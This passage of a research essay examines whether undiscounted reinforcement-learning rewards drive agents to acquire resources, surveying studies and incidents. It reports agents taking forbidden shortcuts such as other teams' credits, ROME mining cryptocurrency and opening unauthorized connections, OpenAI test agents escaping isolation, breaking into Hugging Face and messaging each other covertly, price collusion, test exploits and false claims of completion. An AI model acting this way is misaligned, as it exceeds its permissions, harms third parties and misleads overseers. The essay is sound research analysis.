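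The fall in instrumental answers is more convincing. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

Alparslan and colleagues define the objective for this kind of training as the expected score from the answer checker, with no discount. If undiscounted rewards generally taught models to value access and survival, the rate should have risen. The researchers suggest that checking mathematics or programming answers gives a model little reason to acquire resources, and that later training narrowed its output to the kinds of reasoning that earned reward.

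The limit of 1,024 tokens per response is another possible reason for the fall. If that limit included the model's reasoning, later versions that reasoned for longer might have reached it before stating a plan. The test also measures what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it does with real tools.

### Acquisition as a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models tools and seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the agent could request more or take another team's credits without approval. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

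The researchers also varied whether the shortcut was permitted, whether it helped and whether the official procedure worked.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, official procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. How useful a step was mattered much more, as expected if agents take these steps because they help with the task. This is consistent with the condition p′ > p for worthwhile setup, but it is not evidence that the agents ignore delay.

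When the official procedure is blocked, its chance of success is zero. Any route with a positive chance then has a higher expected return at every γ above 0, however many steps it takes. A learner trained with γ = 0.95 would have the same reason to take the shortcut as one trained with γ = 1. The discount therefore shouldn't affect the choice in the condition that produced the most acquisition.

The shortcut was also often quick. In the cloud task, a transfer tool could cover the shortfall at once. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence of a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and it typically turned to the shortcut after the procedure stalled. This persistence is consistent with training in which late success keeps its full value, but also with a model that has learned to be helpful and avoids leaving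 requests unfinished.

Instructions also had a large effect. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for acquisition that a task didn't require. Seven models worked as administrators of a simulated Linux system, completing ten tasks in a row with up to 25 turns per task. Files persisted between tasks, and the agent could see the names of the tasks ahead, so access or tools gained early might have helped later. After correcting for errors by the model that judged the logs, they estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5% per model across 2,800 tasks.

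These low rates are evidence against the idea that agents stockpile resources whenever they have time. They are weaker evidence about agents that need more resources, because Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could complete with what it already had. In such tasks, extra access adds little to the chance of success, so an undiscounted objective gives the agent almost no reason to seek it.

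### ROME's unrequested use of computing power

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by Alibaba researchers, describes a case from the training of ROME, an open model that writes software and works at a command line. A company firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. When they compared the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

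The agent mined cryptocurrency on processors assigned to training and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. Neither action was prompted or needed for the tasks. Alerts recurred across several runs, though the researchers don't give the number of incidents. They describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning.

Mining does not seem to have been instrumental to the task. ROME earned a positive reward only when its work passed all the unit tests, and cryptocurrency doesn't help code pass them. Unless the agent could spend the proceeds on something useful before the episode ended, mining would at best have left its undiscounted return unchanged.

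ROME is also a poor example of training without a discount. Its final algorithm divides an attempt into segments that usually end with a tool call, and multiplies the reward by a factor γ for each segment between an action and the end. The researchers wanted to give more credit to the steps closest to success and less to early failures, such as invalid tool calls. They allow any γ above 0 and up to 1, and don't link the incidents to a particular value or algorithm. If γ was already below 1, the behaviour appeared despite the discount.

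ROME could have learned the behaviour by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained on code from about a million software repositories and on recorded attempts by stronger models, some of which may have contained mining programs or commands for remote connections. Reinforcement learning could then have preserved the behaviour by accident, because an update that reinforces a successful attempt also reinforces actions in it that didn't contribute to the success. Neither this explanation nor the developers' own has been tested with a comparison run.

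### The 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work in isolation gained internet access, credentials and administrator rights on OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were looking for answers to their test questions, and the activity continued for days.

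The agents shared information through messages that OpenAI hadn't authorized. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

This is the clearest case of lengthy acquisition in pursuit of a task, and it resembles what one might predict for a learner whose reward doesn't shrink with delay. But the agents were mostly stuck on tasks where the direct route had almost no chance of success. As with the blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices*, a slow route with some chance of success would score higher than a quick failure even under a heavily discounted objective. OpenAI hasn't published the discount it used, so it isn't known whether these models were trained without one.

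OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* provides better evidence about the role of training. A review of earlier training runs found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no control for this, so the agent gained administrator rights and used them to change the time. Such attempts earned positive rewards, which could make the behaviour more common. The acquisition step led to success within the same episode, so the reward applied to that step too, even though the developers hadn't intended it.

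In July, most of the agents kept working long after they had found the answer that the test required. They had read a public description of the test and thought the check would also examine how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra work could not raise their scores.

Others stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might help the group. An agent scored on its own task gets no credit for this. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from training in which agents are supposed to work together. It also found that agents adopted goals from one another's messages, although some refused to take part.

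OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. This change in setting does not alter the discount used in training, so much of the behaviour depended on the test conditions. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in.

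### Simulated businesses

In business simulations, acquisition is part of the task. One of the best known is Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model runs a vending machine and has to obtain capital and manage stock. Each decision is simple, but models' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

The testing company Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a task of many millions of tokens in which the model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. The headline score averages five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

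A model has to buy stock before it can sell any, so a profitable year shows that it can spend money now for income later. The instructions and the simulation's rules are enough to explain this behavior, and models have also been trained on a lot of text about how shops work. Undercutting a price agreement could attract customers and raise profit over the whole year, so it isn't necessarily a sign of impatience.

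Even if a model were trained on this simulation, we might learn little about its discount. If every run lasts a year, takes about the same number of turns and earns a single score based on the final balance, discounting shrinks every strategy's score by about the same factor, so the most profitable strategy stays the best at any γ above 0. A discount would matter if training rewarded each sale as it happened, because income from stock would then arrive later than the payment for it.

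The final balance also doesn't show why an agent succeeded, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending operations at several sites, measures parts of the work separately. To study preparation, researchers would need to know what an agent bought and when, and whether a quicker plan would have earned as much.

### Agents that take the quick payoff

Agents with plenty of time often don't use it to prepare. OpenAI reports that most of the cheating it sees is simple, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a program's version history. Azarm and colleagues found that specification gaming (satisfying the stated test without doing the intended work) was more pronounced than power-seeking. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes, such as flawed measures of success and self-grading, often learned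 to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Some agents also claim success they haven't achieved. In *Instrumental Choices*, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3 Flash said they had submitted an analysis although the official submission had not succeeded. Another agent called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such statements don't prove deliberate deception.

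Suppose an agent can either prepare and do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the test. The first row below uses the setup route from the earlier worked example.

| Route | Turns | Chance of passing | Expected return, γ = 1 | Expected return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and do the work | 40 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reliable exploit | 3 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Unreliable exploit | 3 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

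At γ = 1, a reliable exploit is better than honest work because it passes more often, and its speed gives it no added advantage. Long preparation doesn't reduce the reward, but it doesn't make a long route better than a short one that works either. An agent that cheats in three turns and one that spends days gathering access may both be following the same undiscounted objective on different tasks.

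The unreliable exploit is more revealing because preparation has the higher return at γ = 1, while the exploit has the higher return at γ = 0.99. If an agent knew the odds and still chose the exploit, it would show a preference for speed that the undiscounted objective can't explain. Reports of cheating rarely include the success rate of the honest approach, so they don't show how often agents make this choice.

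Quick exploits are also easier to discover. Suppose a model has an even chance of taking the required action at each step. On average, it will complete a 3-step exploit once in 8 attempts but a 20-step preparation only about once in a million. Training can therefore reinforce the exploit long before the model first completes the preparation, even if the preparation would earn a higher reward.

Stopping early is harder to explain by the objective alone. With γ = 1, stopping and continuing are equally good when further work has no chance of succeeding, but continuing is better when it would raise the chance of success. An agent that stops in the second case must be responding to something else. It might have learned to stop from a token limit or a length penalty, or, like Chroma's search agent, received too little credit for its early steps.

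False claims of completion need a different explanation, because unit tests don't check the agent's final message. A human rater or a judging model reads that message and could reward a confident report of unfinished work. False claims could also come from imitation. The ROME researchers found that a significant share of their expert demonstrations passed the tests despite logical errors, so a model that copied them could learn to stop once its code passes, even if the logic is wrong.

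Stopping can also be the right decision. When GPT-5.5 faced the blocked credit procedure in *Instrumental Choices*, it reported the remaining shortfall and left the task incomplete. A pass-or-fail test would score this the same as any other failure. Graders can change the reward for stopping without changing the discount, and OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

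### What observation alone can show

| Case | Discount used in training | What the researchers or developers compared | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alparslan and colleagues | None in the stated objective | Stages of training | Response limit, judging, training tasks with little to acquire |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Not stated for the ten models | Permission, usefulness, blocked procedures | Policy wording, easy access to the shortcut |
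| Azarm and colleagues | Not stated for the seven models | Prompts with and without threats or warnings | Sufficient ordinary routes, judging |
| *Let It Flow* | Adjustable, value at the time unknown | No comparison for the incidents | Imitation, accidental reinforcement |
| OpenAI | Not published | Task difficulty, reasoning effort, instructions and software | Impossible tasks, the reward check, messages from other agents |
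| Business simulations | Not stated for the models tested | Different models | Instructions, knowledge of business |

None of these comparisons varies the discount. Researchers can observe that an agent acquired something and, by changing the task in a controlled way, show that usefulness or instructions affected how often it did so. Training records can also show that such steps earned reward and became more common. To attribute the increase to γ = 1, researchers would also have to show that the steps would have been rarer under a discount (γ < 1).

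The most informative cases would be tasks where a quick honest route already works and slow preparation raises the chance of success only slightly, because discounted and undiscounted objectives favour different choices there. In most of the reported incidents, the agent instead had no working route or found a shortcut that was quick and effective.

Developers could find the informative cases in their existing records by selecting training tasks that the model passes both with and without preparation. They could then estimate the success rate of each approach and track how often the model prepares as training proceeds. Tasks where preparation does not affect success would serve as the control, as in the earlier proposal for testing setup steps.
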